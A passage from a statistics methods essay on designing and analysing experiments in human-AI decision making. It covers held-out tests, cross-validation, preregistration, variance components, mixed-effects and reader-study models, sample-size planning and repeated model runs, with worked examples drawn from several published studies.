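Before collecting data, Xu and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 items to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference between a hybrid and the AI. They based this on an earlier study in which the hybrid scored 89.3% and the AI 87.7%. They collected 1,586 items but used 634 of them for fitting, so the test had about two-thirds of the planned number. The observed gain was 0.4 points, a quarter of the 1.6 they had planned for. They acknowledge that the study was underpowered for a gain that small and put its power after the fact at 5.4%, which adds little information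 beyond the interval. Researchers who use a split should apply the sample-size calculation to the held-out part alone.

### Testing on new people, agents and policies

Xu and colleagues could test their rules on answers they already had, because the rules only decided which answer to use. Researchers who change what participants see need new participants, because the old data contains no responses to the new version.

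In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) faced this problem in a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red, and could then change their guess. The AI's estimates were accurate on average, but in one version the researchers biased the visible cards so that the AI's confidence was poorly aligned with people's confidence.

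To correct the AI's estimates for this, the researchers sorted games into 20 groups by the participant's own confidence and the AI's estimate, then replaced the estimate in each group with the group's true average share of red cards. This required data on people's confidence, so they recruited 302 participants solely to fit the correction and kept 260 after exclusions. They then compared a new group of 100 people who played with the corrected estimates with 102 others who saw the original ones. Both the people and the piles in the test were new, although the piles came from the same distribution.

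The correction raised the share of final guesses that matched the best possible guess by an estimated 2 points. The evidence for an improvement was strong in games where the participant's first guess was already the best one. In the other games, the statistical model put the probability of any improvement at only 72% (odds of 2.59 to 1). The researchers also excluded people who gave unusual answers to the attention checks, which removed 17 of the 102 people with the original estimates but only 9 of the 100 with the corrected ones. This imbalance makes such a small effect harder to interpret. The test also used the same game and the same AI as the fitting, so it cannot show whether the correction would help with real decisions.

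#### New artificial agents

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, trained models to predict people's choices in a mobile game and held out the artificial agents that people dealt with. Each agent played a travel agent who had seven reviews of a hotel and showed the player one, and the player then decided whether to go. One agent always showed the best review, for example, while another showed the best review for good hotels and the worst for bad ones.

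The training data came from 210 players who faced six agents, and the test data came from 35 other players who faced six different agents. Adding simulated players to the training data raised one model's accuracy on the whole test set from 82.6% to 83.6%. The abstract instead reports an improvement of 7.1 points, which applies to the 15% of cases on which repeated training runs of the original model disagreed.

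The players and agents in the test data were new, but the 1,068 hotels were the same as in training. One of the simpler prediction methods depended on this, because it looked up how many players in the training data had accepted a hotel after reading the same review and could not make a prediction for a new review. Shapira and colleagues defend reusing the hotels by arguing that the hotels on a real platform change slowly. That is reasonable for predicting how customers of an existing platform will respond to a new travel agent, but the result may not carry over to new hotels.

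The test of new agents is also narrower than its 15,625 decisions make it seem, because only six of the 12 agents were new and all 12 followed simple rules from the same family of 1,179. The published confidence intervals reflect differences between 15 training runs of each model, so they don't measure how much accuracy would change with six other agents or 35 other players.

#### New policies

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested whether results from one condition could predict the results of others. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false, given GPT-4o's probability that each was true. The researchers estimated how often people were right at each probability. When the AI gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they contributed information beyond the AI's prediction. When the AI gave a probability below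 33% or above 69%, people were right less often than if they had followed the AI.

From this curve the researchers calculated how accurate five policies would be.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Tried in the first stage? |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | No |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | No |
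| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | Yes |
| People decide everything and see one of three signal levels | 73.2% | No |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | No |

In the second stage, new participants judged eight statements under each policy. The measured accuracy of every policy was within 1.6 points of the prediction, and none of the gaps was significant at the 1% level. In the main comparisons, as predicted, people without the AI did significantly worse than people who saw its probability, and the top two policies in the table were statistically indistinguishable. An error of 1.6 points is as large as the predicted difference between the first and third policies, so the test supports the large difference more firmly than the small ones.

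The participants and four of the policies were new in the second stage, but many of the statements were not. Both stages drew at random from the same 41,969 statements. The 45,030 judgments in the first stage would have covered about two-thirds of them, so about two-thirds of the judgments in the second stage concerned statements already judged in the first. Agarwal and colleagues also used the whole database to calibrate the AI's probabilities. Neither overlap is likely to matter much, because the curve depends on the AI's probability, not on which statement was judged, and each calibration group had about 210 statements, so no single statement had much influence.

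The AI was the same in both stages. Agarwal and colleagues also combine the curve from 2024 with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released two years later, and predict that the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This prediction has not been tested, because no participants worked with the new model.

The four studies differ in what was new when the researchers tested their findings.

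| Study | Items | Participants | AI system | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | New | Mostly the same | Same | Same |
| Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez | New, from the same distribution | New | Same, with corrected estimates | One new |
| Shapira and colleagues | Same | New | Six new agents of the same type | Same game |
| Agarwal and colleagues | About two-thirds reused | New | Same | Four of five new |

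### Single split, cross-validation or a fresh sample

Cross-validation gets more use out of existing data. Researchers divide the items into, say, five parts, fit the rule on four and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test once, and combine the results. If the claim is about new people, they have to divide the people instead.

| Method | Cost | Precision | Protection |
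|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | No new data | Only the held-out part counts | Good for the unit that the researchers split, until they use the test results to choose |
| Cross-validation | No new data, more computing | Every case counts once | Similar, but it tests a procedure for making rules and not one final rule |
| Fresh sample | New participants, items or both | As high as the budget allows | Best, if the researchers fix every choice first |

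With cross-validation, Xu and colleagues could have tested their rules on all 1,586 items. If the rules had behaved similarly on the extra items, the standard error would have fallen from about 0.39 to 0.30 points, but a gain of 0.4 points would still not have been significant. The true uncertainty would also be somewhat larger than this estimate, because the five rules share most of their fitting data and their errors are related.

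When researchers try several rules and report the one with the best cross-validated score, that score tends to be too high. To avoid this, they need a second layer of cross-validation, in which they choose the rule again each time using only the four fitting parts. Neither cross-validation nor a single split can show how people would respond to a new interface or explanation they never saw.

A fresh sample can also reveal findings that depended on the date or on the particular group of participants. For online studies, the cost is often moderate. Xu and colleagues paid £15 an hour for sessions that lasted 53 minutes on average, so another 420 participants would cost about £5,600 before platform fees. With doctors or judges, the cost can be prohibitive, and a split by person may be the best option.

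### A protocol for one clean test

Whichever method researchers use, the order of the steps is the same.

1. **Pilot.** Try out tasks, prompts, interfaces and measures on development participants and items. There is no limit on how often researchers can do this.
2. **Choose.** Use the development data to settle on the conditions to compare, the main outcome and any thresholds. If several routing rules are available, pick one here.
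3. **Freeze and record.** Write down every choice, including the exclusion rules, the sample size, the stopping point and the exact version of the AI. Save the analysis code and run it on the pilot data to make sure that it works.
4. **Collect or open the held-out data once.** Run the saved analysis. Score the AI alone on the same held-out items, using the same outputs that participants see.
5. **Report every condition tested.** Include the versions that lost in the pilot and say how many there were.

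If something goes wrong in the fourth step, for example if half of the participants could not load the AI's advice, the researchers have to fix the fault. The data they have looked at become development data, and the repaired experiment needs a new sample. Researchers can look at a reusable holdout more than once, but it requires far more cases than most experiments with people have.

Xu and colleagues could have followed the protocol with little extra work. They could have compared the routing rules and the confidence methods by cross-validation within the 634 fitting items, chosen one of each, and scored that combination on the 952 test items. They could still have reported the other rules as secondary results.

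### What preregistration adds

Preregistration lets other people check the third step. Readers can compare a dated public plan with the paper and see whether an outcome was dropped or an exclusion rule changed, instead of having to trust the researchers' memory of which analysis they planned. If a plan for the hybrid study had specified the two-threshold rule, for instance, readers would know that its result on the low-confidence items was a loss of two items, not a gain of five.

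A plan can also cover choices that researchers can't make until they have seen some data. Agarwal and colleagues registered both stages of their experiment before they knew which policies they would test, and said they would update the plan after the first stage. In the update, they specified the policies, raised their number from four to five, and cut the statements per policy from ten to eight to keep the session the same length. The first-stage results were development data, so using them to revise the plan did not compromise the second stage.

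Preregistration cannot repair a poor design. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on persistence, participants with an AI could pass the exclusion test by asking it for the answers. Preregistering that rule would have left the comparison just as biased. Preregistration also does not add participants, remove items that appear on both sides of a split, or make a result from one AI apply to another.

A vague plan also lets researchers make most of their analysis choices after seeing the data. The hypothesis "AI advice will improve decisions", for example, lets them choose later between overall accuracy and accuracy on disputed items, or between majority answers and individual ones. A useful plan specifies one outcome, one comparison and one model, so that two people who follow it with the same data get the same number.

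The date on a preregistered plan shows when the researchers filed it, but not what they had already seen. Readers can check this fairly easily for new participants, because their sessions are dated. Checking is harder for public questions and stored logs, which existed before the plan, and for AI outputs, which researchers can generate privately as often as they like before registering.

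## How much does each condition vary, and why?

A clean test on held-out data removes the bias from tuning, but the result can still vary by chance. The simple formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), usually understates this variation because decisions by the same person or about the same item are not independent.

Suppose 100 people each judge the same 20 scans and get 70% right. If these were 2,000 independent decisions, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage point. But the decisions aren't independent, because an unclear scan will mislead most of the 100 people. If the researchers had happened to pick a few more unclear scans, nearly everyone's score would have been lower.

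### Variance components

A variance component is the part of the total variance that comes from one source. When people are right 70% of the time, the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The table splits this total into three parts, whose sizes are invented for illustration. Each part's standard deviation, the square root of its variance, is in percentage points.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | Meaning |
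|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.010 | 10 points | Some people are better at the task |
| Items | 0.024 | 15 points | Some items are harder |
| Residual | 0.176 | 42 points | Everything else |

The residual is large because a person with a 70% chance of being right still scores either 0% or 100% on a single item. It also includes the combination of participant and item, as when a birdwatcher knows one rare species well. Researchers can separate this combination from random error only if people judge the same item more than once. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an example from Hönekopp (2006), in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between judges made up 15% of the variance, differences between faces 26%, the combination of judge and face (one judge's taste for a particular face) 33%, and random error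 26%.

The design effect is the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance of an average. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites the standard formula from survey research, 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the number of answers in a cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In the example, each participant is a cluster of 20 answers with ρ = 0.010/0.21 ≈ 0.05, which adds 0.9 to the design effect. Each item is a cluster of 100 answers with ρ = 0.024/0.21 ≈ 0.11, which adds 11.3. The total design effect is 1 + 0.9 + 11.3 = 13.2. The 2,000 decisions therefore measure the average score about as precisely as 150 independent decisions would, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

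### The standard error of a difference

Suppose that one group of n participants gets AI advice, another group of n does not, and both judge the same m items. The variance of the difference between their average scores is

variance = 2P/n + T/m + 2E/(nm).

P is the variance between participants, E is the residual variance, and T is the variance of the true effect across items. The formula includes T because advice helps more on some items than on others. It leaves out item difficulty because a hard item lowers both groups' scores equally. The formula follows from Judd and colleagues' results for this design. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes their item variance a quarter of T.

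T can be large because everyone who judges an item usually gets the same advice, whether right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of items, and its advice raises people's accuracy by 11.5 points when it is right and lowers it by 26 points when it is wrong. The average gain is 0.8 × 11.5 − 0.2 × 26 = 4 points, and the standard deviation across items is 15 points, so T = 0.15² = 0.0225. The expected gain is nearly 8 points if the AI happens to be right on 18 of the 20 items in the experiment, but close to zero if it is right on 14.

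With P = 0.01, T = 0.0225, E = 0.176, n = 100 and m = 20,

variance = 0.000200 + 0.001125 + 0.000176 = 0.001501,

and the standard error is √0.001501 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points.

| Calculation | Participants per group | Items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 20 | 3.9 points |
| Twice the participants | 200 | 20 | 3.6 points |
| Twice the items | 100 | 40 | 2.9 points |
| Original design, ignoring T | 100 | 20 | 1.9 points |

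Three-quarters of the variance comes from T/m, which adding participants does not reduce. Even with a million people in each group, the standard error would be 3.4 points.

If advice makes no difference on average and researchers ignore T, they will find a significant effect about 33% of the time instead of 5%. With 1,000 people per group, the figure rises to about 72%, because the standard error they calculate shrinks as the groups grow while the real one hardly changes.

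Researchers who script the advice can remove part of T. If they always make the advice right on exactly 16 of 20 items, its accuracy no longer varies between samples of items. The standard error shrinks only if the analysis also includes whether the advice was correct on each item. Findings from this design apply to an adviser that is right 80% of the time. When a language model writes new advice for each participant, variation between its runs is another source of variance.

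### How a mixed-effects model estimates the components

Researchers usually estimate the components with a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that combines fixed effects, such as the average effect of advice, with random effects, which are the deviations of individual participants and items from the average. For the two-group experiment the model is

score = average + effect × c + participant + item + (item's own effect) × c + residual,

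where c is +½ with advice and −½ without it. P is the variance of the participant term, T is the variance of the items' own effects, and E is the variance of the residual.

With complete data, researchers could do nearly the same by hand. Participants' average scores over 20 items vary because people differ and because each average contains residual noise. The variance of these averages is P + E/20 = 0.0188, and subtracting E/20 = 0.0088 leaves P = 0.01. The variance of the observed gains on each item is T + 2E/100 = 0.0260, and subtracting 2E/100 = 0.0035 leaves T = 0.0225. A mixed-effects model makes these estimates jointly and can also handle missing answers.

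In R, a programming language for statistics, the model takes one line with the lme4 package:

`lmer(score ~ c + (1 | participant) + (c | item))`

The last term is easy to get wrong. With `(1 | item)` instead of `(c | item)`, items can differ in difficulty but the advice has the same effect on all of them, so the model omits T. Researchers can then report random effects for participants and items and still publish a standard error close to 1.9 points when it should be 3.9. The individual-level model in the hybrid study by Xu and colleagues also omitted T.

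For right-or-wrong answers, researchers often use a logistic version of the model, which works with the odds of being right. Its variance components are on a different scale, so readers can't put them directly into the formula above.

### When items can be treated as fixed

Leaving T out is legitimate if the claim is only about the items in the experiment. Statisticians call the items fixed in that case, and random if they stand for a larger set. The psychologist Katie Wolsiefer points out that results from an analysis with fixed items generalize only to new participants who see exactly the same items.

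Suppose a bank wants to know whether AI advice helps its staff answer 20 compliance questions that never change. Only those questions matter, so the standard error is 1.9 points. A hospital has to use a standard error of 3.9 points because it will see new scans next year. If both observe a gain of 6 points, the 95% confidence interval is 2.2 to 9.8 points for the bank and −1.6 to 13.6 for the hospital. The bank can conclude that advice helps with its questions, but the hospital can't yet conclude that it helps with scans of this kind.

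Experimenters rarely draw their items at random from a well-defined set. If they picked difficult scans by hand, a random effect for items lets them generalize to other difficult scans picked the same way, but not to the scans that arrive on an ordinary day.

#### From word lists to AI advice

The argument for treating items as a sample comes from research on language. Psychologists in the 1960s tested people on short lists of words and drew conclusions about language in general, using statistical tests that accounted only for differences between people. Herbert Clark (1973) named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace his critique to earlier work by Coleman (1964), and add that there are so many possible sentences that any set of test sentences has to be a sample.

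Clark's remedy was a shortcut that researchers could calculate by hand. They estimate the variance of the difference between conditions once from participants' averages, as 2P/n + 2E/(nm), and once from items' averages, as T/m + 2E/(nm), then add the two. This counts the residual term, 2E/(nm), twice, which makes the standard error slightly too large. In the example, it is 4.1 points instead of 3.9.

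Many researchers instead ran the two tests separately and claimed an effect if both were significant. Simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) showed that this rule can still produce more false positives than the intended 5%. In the example, a gain of 7.3 points is 3.8 standard errors from zero in the test by participants and 2.0 in the test by items, so it passes both. With the correct standard error, it is 1.9 standard errors from zero and is not significant.

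Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that social psychologists still seldom accounted for the sampling of items, despite repeated warnings since Clark. They recommended the mixed-effects model, which accounts for the sampling of both participants and items in a single analysis, and demonstrated it on several well-known data sets. Their 2017 review cites a meta-analysis of lie-detection research in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

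Experiments on human-AI decisions also differ widely in their number of items. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, some experiments measured accuracy on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15. With T = 0.0225, the items alone contribute a standard error of 0.7 points with 500 images and 3.9 points with 15. Vaccaro and colleagues weighted the experiments by their variance across participants, as is usual. They list as a limitation that this could give too much weight to an experiment with many people and 15 images.

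### Readers and cases in radiology

A study of an imaging method has to support claims about radiologists and patients outside the study, so radiology has a standard design for this problem. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists (the readers) interpret images from many patients (the cases). *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requires this design when it evaluates imaging products before they go on sale.

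In the fully crossed design, every reader judges every case with both methods, for example with and without an AI's marks on the scan. The two readings are often at least a month apart, so readers are less likely to remember the case. Comparing each reader with themselves cancels out differences in general skill, leaving only differences in how much each reader gains from the AI.

The usual outcome is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Readers rate how suspicious each case looks, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The statistician Stephen Hillis explains that the ordinary mixed-effects model doesn't work here because an AUC is calculated from a whole set of cases, so there is no score for each case to put into the model.

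Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published the first successful method for such data in 1992, according to the textbook chapter *DBM method background*. Obuchowski and Rockette published the method that has become the standard in 1995.

1. Researchers calculate one AUC for each reader with each method. Ten readers and two methods give 20 AUCs.
2. They model each AUC as an average, plus the effect of the method, the reader's general skill, the reader's own response to the method, and an error.
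3. They let the errors be correlated, because all the AUCs come from the same cases. They estimate the correlations from the case data, for instance by recalculating the AUCs with one case left out at a time.
4. They use these estimates to calculate the variance of the difference between the methods.

For r readers, this variance is

variance = (2/r) × [R + V − C₁ + (r − 1)(C₂ − C₃)].

R is the variance in how readers respond to the method, and V is the variance of the errors. The other three terms are covariances, which measure how much two errors vary together. C₁ applies to one reader using both methods, C₂ to two readers using the same method, and C₃ to two readers using different methods. As the number of readers grows, the variance approaches 2(C₂ − C₃). This remainder shrinks only if the researchers add cases, and for simple accuracy it equals T/m.

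Researchers can also treat the readers or the cases as fixed, and *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* covers both options as special cases. The method also has versions for other designs. In *Obuchowski-Rockette analysis for multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) readers-nested-in-test study designs*, Hillis and Sol (2023) analyze data in which 53 Australian and 15 Singaporean radiologists judged the same cases. These data have the same structure as the two-group experiment above.

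Researchers currently use this method to evaluate AI tools. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 reader study, used it to compare AUCs, treating both readers and cases as random effects. The study used mixed-effects models for accuracy, which, unlike AUC, has a score for each case. The AI improved the AUC modestly but did not significantly change accuracy.

### Why each condition needs its own variance

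The calculations above assume that P and E are the same with and without advice. AI advice can change both, so researchers should report the variation in each condition separately.

AI advice can make participants' scores more alike. In the extreme case, all 100 participants copy an AI that is right on 16 of 20 items. Everyone scores 80%, so a standard error calculated from differences between participants is zero. But the AI might be right on 14 or 18 of another 20 items. The standard error across items is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 20) ≈ 8.9 points, because the 2,000 decisions are copies of only 20 independent AI answers. As participants follow the AI more closely, their scores become more similar and accuracy varies more from item to item. If researchers report only the spread between participants, the condition with advice will look more precise than it is.

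Scores also vary less when the average is near 0% or 100%. Suppose two people score 60% and 80% alone, and advice multiplies each person's odds of being right by ten. They now score 94% and 98%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 4. The spread due to luck shrinks too. If everyone has the same ability and judges 20 equally difficult items, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points when the average is 70% and about 5 points when it is 95%. A narrower spread with advice is therefore weak evidence that the AI helped weaker participants catch up, unless the researchers account for this effect.

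Unequal variances can also make a pooled t-test unreliable when the groups differ in size. Suppose 50 people work alone and 150 work with advice, and their scores have standard deviations of 15 and 5 points, respectively. The standard error of the difference is √(15²/50 + 5²/150) ≈ 2.2 points. A pooled t-test gives 1.4 points because it assumes both groups have the same variance and estimates it mainly from the larger group. If advice makes no difference on average, the test will still give a significant result about 20% of the time. With the group sizes reversed, it will almost never do so, and the researchers could miss a real effect. Equal group sizes largely prevent the problem, and Welch's t-test avoids it at any group size by estimating a separate variance for each group. A mixed-effects model can also estimate a separate participant variance for each condition.

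### Advice on treating sepsis

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI advice on 228 US critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the physicians had to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Each physician judged at least four of the same six difficult cases and chose from 14 to 16 treatments for each. Five experts had rated every treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

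Physicians were randomly assigned to one of three kinds of advice, and everyone judged one randomly chosen case without any.

| Condition | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

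None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice. Showing the recommended treatment did significantly better than showing the options to avoid, with 2.08 times the odds of an optimal choice (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12, p = 0.002). Sivaraman and colleagues had preregistered a different outcome, the experts' full seven-point rating, but replaced it in the main text because the rating is harder to interpret. The preregistered analysis supports the same conclusion with weaker evidence (p = 0.049).

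The researchers used a logistic mixed-effects model with random effects for physician and case, to account for some physicians being better and some cases harder. They don't describe a term that lets the effect of advice vary between cases. If the model had no such term, its intervals leave out that variation (T) and apply only to new physicians judging these same six cases.

With only six cases, T could matter a lot. The reported interval implies a standard error of roughly 4 points for the 13.4-point gap between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid. If the true gap varies between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, that variation contributes a standard error of √(0.0225/6) ≈ 6.1 points. The combined standard error is then about 7.3 points, and the interval runs from about −1 to +28. T is unknown, and six cases can give only a very rough estimate of it. But there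 is good evidence that physicians used the advice differently from case to case. Compared with unaided physicians, they chose treatments next to the recommended one on the grid of options less often when the recommendation was good (21% against 49%) and more often when it was poor (39% against 26%), although that increase alone was not significant.

The AI's score is even less certain. The 31.8% apparently means that the AI recommended an optimal treatment in two of the six cases. Sivaraman and colleagues give a confidence interval of 28.8% to 34.5%, which can't include the uncertainty from the choice of cases, because one more success would have raised the score by about 17 points. If the six cases had been a random sample, an interval for two successes out of six would run from 4% to 78%. But the researchers selected the cases for their complexity, so the finding that physicians did better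 than the AI applies mainly to these cases.

The study also offers some evidence that advice made physicians' choices more alike. Without advice, they chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. Among unaided physicians, 8.0% chose the treatment that the AI recommended, compared with 26.8% of those who saw the recommendation. If these shares were the same in every case, two randomly chosen physicians would both pick that treatment less than 1% of the time without advice and about 7% of the time with it. The accuracy scores don't show this shift, because the variance of a right-or-wrong answer is almost the same at 47% accuracy as at 56%.

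Sivaraman and colleagues report neither the number of different treatments physicians chose with advice nor the variance components in each condition, so it's unclear whether the physicians' choices became less varied overall. They have published the anonymized responses and analysis code, so other researchers could calculate both.

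## How many participants, items and runs are enough?

Once researchers have estimated the variance components, they can calculate how small an effect an experiment could detect before running it. Power is the probability of a statistically significant result if the true effect has a given size. The smallest detectable effect is the true effect at which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, it equals 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and 80% of estimates will meet that threshold if the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

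### A sample size for a 5-point difference

To plan for a 5-point difference in accuracy, researchers need to know how much participants' scores vary, which they can take from an earlier experiment on a similar task. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, had people answer 12 logic questions with an AI's advice. The average score was 57% and the standard deviation between participants was 16 points. For two groups of n people, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.16² / n). It has to be 5/2.8 ≈ 1.8 points, so

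n = 2 × 2.8² × 0.16² / 0.05² ≈ 161.

The experiment needs 161 people in each group, or 322 in total. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

This calculation treats the 12 questions as fixed. To generalize to other questions, the researchers also have to account for how much the effect varies between questions. The next table does this with the invented variance components from the earlier two-group example.

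| Participants per group | Items | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Everyone judges the same 20 | 10.8 points |
| 225 | Everyone judges the same 20 | 10.1 points |
| 1,000 | Everyone judges the same 20 | 9.5 points |
| 225 | Each person judges 20 from a pool of 150 | 5.0 points |

With 225 people per group, spreading the judgments over 150 items halves the smallest detectable effect, although each person still judges only 20. The same number of people in each group (here 30) have to judge each item, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The researchers also have to find 150 items with known answers, which can be the expensive part.

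### Planning for a "medium" effect

The hardest number to choose is the effect size to plan for. Many researchers use a "medium" effect, from the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb. Gaole He and colleagues did this for an experiment with four conditions, with or without a tutorial and with or without explanations. They entered the medium value, f = 0.25, into a power calculator, where f is the standard deviation of the condition averages divided by the standard deviation of participants within a condition. With a significance threshold of 0.0125, to allow for four hypotheses, the required sample was 244 people. They analyzed data from 249.

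If the tutorial were the only factor that had an effect, f = 0.25 would mean a gap of 8 points in accuracy. The same f would mean a gap of 13.5 points in how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, because that outcome varies more. Neither figure is based on how much a tutorial might help. If the tutorial added 5 points of accuracy, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time. Some of the hypotheses also concerned subgroups, such as people who overestimated their own performance, and each condition had only 20 to 30 such people.

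Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested six versions of an AI loan adviser on 288 people. They planned for a medium effect, which they wrote as d = 0.25 in some calculations and f = 0.25 in others, but d and f are different measures of effect size. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and for two equal groups f = 0.25 corresponds to d = 0.5.

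In this experiment, the estimated effect of one type of explanation on accuracy had a standard error of 0.16 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of being right). At the study's significance threshold of 0.01, the smallest detectable effect is 3.42 × 0.16 ≈ 0.55, enough to raise accuracy from 60% to 72%. The estimated effect was 0.34, which would raise accuracy from 60% to about 68%. A bank might well pay for that gain, but it was not statistically significant at that threshold.

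*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against using Cohen's conventional effect sizes without a justification from the field. Where no benchmarks exist, it suggests planning for d = 0.3 to 0.4, but that range is also a convention. A better starting point is the smallest gain that would change a decision. For example, if an adviser is worth its price to a bank only when it adds at least 3 points of accuracy, the researchers should plan to detect a 3-point gain. With a standard deviation of 16 points, that takes about 446 people per group.

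### Why interactions need more data

An interaction is a difference between two effects. Testing the claim that explanations help only novices means comparing their effect on novices with their effect on experts. Suppose N people are split equally into four groups (novices and experts, each with and without explanations), and scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ.

- The main effect of explanations compares one half of the sample with the other half, so its standard error is 2σ/√N.
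- The interaction is (novices with − novices without) − (experts with − experts without). Each of the four averages uses only a quarter of the sample, so the standard error is 4σ/√N.

An interaction needs four times as many people as a main effect of the same size because its standard error is twice as large. With σ = 16 points, a 5-point main effect requires 322 people and a 5-point interaction requires 1,288. The interaction is 5 points if explanations add 5 points for novices and nothing for experts. If they add 2.5 points for experts, the interaction is only 2.5 points and the experiment needs about 5,100 people.

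Researchers sometimes avoid this requirement by testing novices and experts separately. Suppose there are 80 people in each of the four groups. Novices gain 6 points (p = 0.02) and experts gain 2 (p = 0.43), so the researchers conclude that explanations help only novices. But the difference between the two gains is 4 points with a standard error of 3.6 (p = 0.26), so the data are compatible with explanations helping novices and experts equally.

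*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) had far fewer participants. They played a naval battle game with advice from two AI systems, one for attack and one for defense. The four groups differed in whether the systems displayed their confidence and in the order of easy and hard games. After exclusions, the groups had 8, 8, 5 and 5 people. Comparing two groups of 8 can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.5 standard deviations, and with two groups of 5 the difference must be at least about 2. If scores varied as much as in the logic experiment, these differences would be 24 and 32 points.

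Parakh and Feigh pooled the groups and compared how people changed their strategy after good and bad games. When they counted scores of at least 1 as good and −1 or lower as bad, the difference was not significant (p = 0.135). With cutoffs of 4 and −4, it was significant (p = 0.043). They concluded that the severity of the outcome matters. That is a claim about an interaction, and finding one result significant and the other not does not test it. The analysis also treated each pair of consecutive games as a separate observation, although each person could supply up to five pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

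### How much do more runs help?

When a language model gives the advice, researchers also have to decide how many times to run it on each item. With R runs on each of m items, the variance of the AI's average score is

variance = B/m + W/(mR).

B is the variation in the AI's probability of being right from one item to the next, and W is the variation between runs on the same item. Adding runs reduces only W's contribution to the variance of the estimate, while adding items reduces both contributions.

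Suppose an AI is always right on 60% of items, always wrong on 20%, and right half the time on the other 20%. Its average score is 70%, with B = 0.16 and W = 0.05.

| Items | Runs per item | Outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.0 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |

Repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + W/B. In this example the factor is 1.31, so even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 13%.

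In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit on real models. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 language models, with two prompts and five runs per prompt, and an automatic judge marked each of the 15,840 programs as right or wrong. The summary figures exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent. For the other 14, the limit ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the interval by at most 23% for the model that varied most, and by 14% for the median model. The possible gain was small because a model's result on a problem rarely changed between runs. On average, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs.

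#### When repetition is worth the cost

If an item costs c₁ to obtain and a run costs c₂, a fixed budget gives the smallest variance when

R = √(W c₁ / (B c₂)).

Zhou and colleagues found a typical W/B of 0.28, so a second run starts to look worthwhile only when an item costs several times as much as a run. In experiments on human-AI decisions, an item often costs far more than that. If experts charge £20 to establish the right answer for a scan and a model call costs £0.02, the formula gives about 17 runs per scan. The exact number hardly matters, though, because 17 runs narrow the interval by only about 2% compared with five.

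The better reason to run each item more than once is that researchers cannot separate B from W with a single run. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per item, then spending the rest of the budget on more items. Readers also need to know the numbers of items and runs to judge a published score. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state both numbers and the uncertainty.

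#### What carries over to experiments with people

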